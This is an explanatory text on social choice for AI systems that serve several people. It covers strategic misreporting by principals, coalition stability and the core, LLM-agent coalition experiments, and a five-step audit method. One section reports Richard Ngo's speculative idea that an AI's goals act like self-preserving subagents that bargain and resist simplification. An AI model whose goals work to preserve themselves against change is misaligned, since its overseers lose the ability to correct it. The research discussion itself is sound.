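An AI usually has to learn its principals' preferences from what they say or do, which gives them a reason to mislead it. Conitzer and colleagues describe three people whose honest ratings of a reply, on a scale from 0 to 10, are 3, 6 and 6. If the AI uses the average, the first person can lower it from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. The same lie would not change the median, which would stay at 6.

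*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people act, infers what they want and then acts for all of them. The paper applies a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. When people care mostly about what the robot does later, the only deterministic rules under which everyone has a best strategy, whatever the others do, are those that allow only two outcomes and those that let one person choose.

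The researchers then tried to fool a standard inference method in a small simulated grid. One person valued two features of the grid at 0.9 and 1 and had no interest in a third. When the other person wanted only the first feature, this person did best by behaving honestly. When the other person wanted only the third, this person did better by giving up some immediate reward to offset the other's influence on the robot.

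That sacrifice suggests a remedy, since people lose more by lying when they bear the consequences of the actions they use to mislead. In a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) prove that people's work reveals their true preferences if they earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own actions. The result suits a team whose assistant does a little extra work, but it offers less protection when an AI does nearly everything.

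Wojtowicz and colleagues describe another remedy for decisions with two possible answers. People vote on each decision separately, and the AI counts only which answer they prefer, so nobody gains by exaggerating. But if the same six people outvote the same four every time, the four get nothing. So a method that gives people no reason to lie can still produce an outcome that a coalition could block.

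A lottery can also pass the test when it results from false reports. Suppose the residents' model chooses the lottery with the largest product of expected utilities, and the six agree to report that letter C is worth 0.45 to them instead of 0.55. The chance of letter A then rises from 1/9 to 3/11. Expected true utility rises from 0.6 to 0.67 for each of the six and falls from 0.49 to 0.4 for each of the four. The new lottery is still in the ex-ante core for everyone's true utilities, so the test can't detect the lie even if the auditor later learns those utilities.

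### Coalitions inside one agent

In *Coalitional agency*, Richard Ngo applies the idea of a coalition to the goals of a single AI. Some researchers expect that as an AI becomes more intelligent, it will simplify its goals until it maximises something that humans would find pointless. Ngo suggests that the AI's existing goals might resist this. The proposal rests on three assumptions:

- An AI's goals behave like smaller agents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves.
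- The AI also has a goal of making its goals more systematic, and bargaining between this goal and the others determines how they develop.
- Outside incentives don't dominate the AI's behaviour, but they affect how much bargaining power each goal has and how easily goals can make binding agreements.

A simple goal that secured influence early enough could keep it long after the rest of the AI had become more intelligent. A goal that favoured humans might also gain power because it could warn them about the other goals, even if it never did. In the language of the core, warning humans would be its outside option.

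Enforcement is the weak point, because a later version of the AI may have to give up a lot to keep an old promise, and the earlier version was probably not clever enough to predict whether it would. Ngo hopes an AI would see that if it breaks its past self's promises, its future self may break the promises it makes now. He calls all of this speculative and hasn't yet formalised it. Without a definition of what each group of goals could secure by itself, nobody can work out which arrangements are in the core.

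### Experiments with coalitions of language models

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) let six language-model agents form teams to answer questions. The agents ran on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, all models from 2024. In each round, one agent could move to another team or work alone. The experiment ended when no agent would move or after 30 rounds.

Guo and colleagues compared six ways of forming teams across 2,400 runs. With ordinary prompts, 41.8 percent of runs ended in a stable arrangement. Asking the agents to reason step by step raised this to 58.4 percent, and asking them specifically about skills, coordination costs and each member's share raised it to 73.2 percent. Agents that gave the same answer when asked the same question again were more likely to reach a stable arrangement.

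"Stable" here means Nash-stable, so no single agent would prefer to move. Guo and colleagues also define core stability, which requires that no group of agents would prefer to leave together, but they don't test for it. Neither property implies the other.

Guo and colleagues' formula for a team's value makes the core easy to work out. It averages the team's best score on each of three skills, subtracts a penalty for coordination and divides the result among the members. With the published skill scores, every agent gets more than 0.51 by working alone and less than 0.20 in any team, so the core contains only the arrangement with no teams. They judged stability by asking the agents what they preferred, so the percentages measure whether those stated preferences settled, not whether the teams served the agents well.

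### How to audit an AI for blocking coalitions

An auditor could test such an AI in five steps.

1. List the principals and everyone else whose values should count. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses "principal" for the companies behind a system as well as the people it affects. One of LaCroix's examples is predictive policing, where the communities most affected have the least access to correcting the system. If the auditor lists only the police departments that bought it, the audit may find no objection at all. People who can't speak for themselves need a representative.

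2. Write down each person's fallback and what each coalition could secure, including how outsiders would respond. This step gives the developer the most room to obtain a favourable result. The figures can also go out of date, especially if the AI itself takes away people's alternatives.

3. Find out how much each person values the possible outcomes, including the one that counts as zero. People may lie, or may not know what they want. If they disagree about what will happen, the auditor should record their beliefs separately from their values.

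4. Search for coalitions that could do better. Thirty people can form more than a billion. If each person is entitled to an equal share of the probability, the auditor can first add up the same ratios of utilities as for the Nash welfare lottery. If no outcome gives a total above the number of people, no coalition can object, but a higher total proves nothing either way. In other settings the auditor may need an approximate search, which can miss a coalition. So can any search that leaves out a good compromise.

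5. Report the largest improvement found, along with the coalition and the outcome it would choose. Tang and colleagues' *incentive ratio* does this for a given coalition by finding the largest factor by which all its members could multiply their utility, and Blair and Larson's α* is a similar measure for proportional shares. The factor becomes infinite if every member now gets nothing and could get something, however little, and it depends on where zero lies.

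The residents show how much the second step matters. The table gives the largest factor for two policies.

| What coalitions can secure | Always letter C | A one time in nine, otherwise C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unless all ten agree | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A share of the probability in proportion to their number | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| Any letter, if they are a majority | 1.82 | 1.67 |

A factor of 1.00 means nobody can object, but it may leave no room for error. Under the second policy and proportional shares, the six get exactly the 0.6 they can claim. If letter C were really worth 0.54 to them instead of 0.55, they would get only 0.59 and could block the policy. Berker and colleagues face the same problem with committees, and suggest choosing the committee that keeps every objection as far as possible from the support it needs. For the residents, a 22 percent chance of A and a 78 percent chance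 of C would give each camp about 8 percent more than it could claim by itself.
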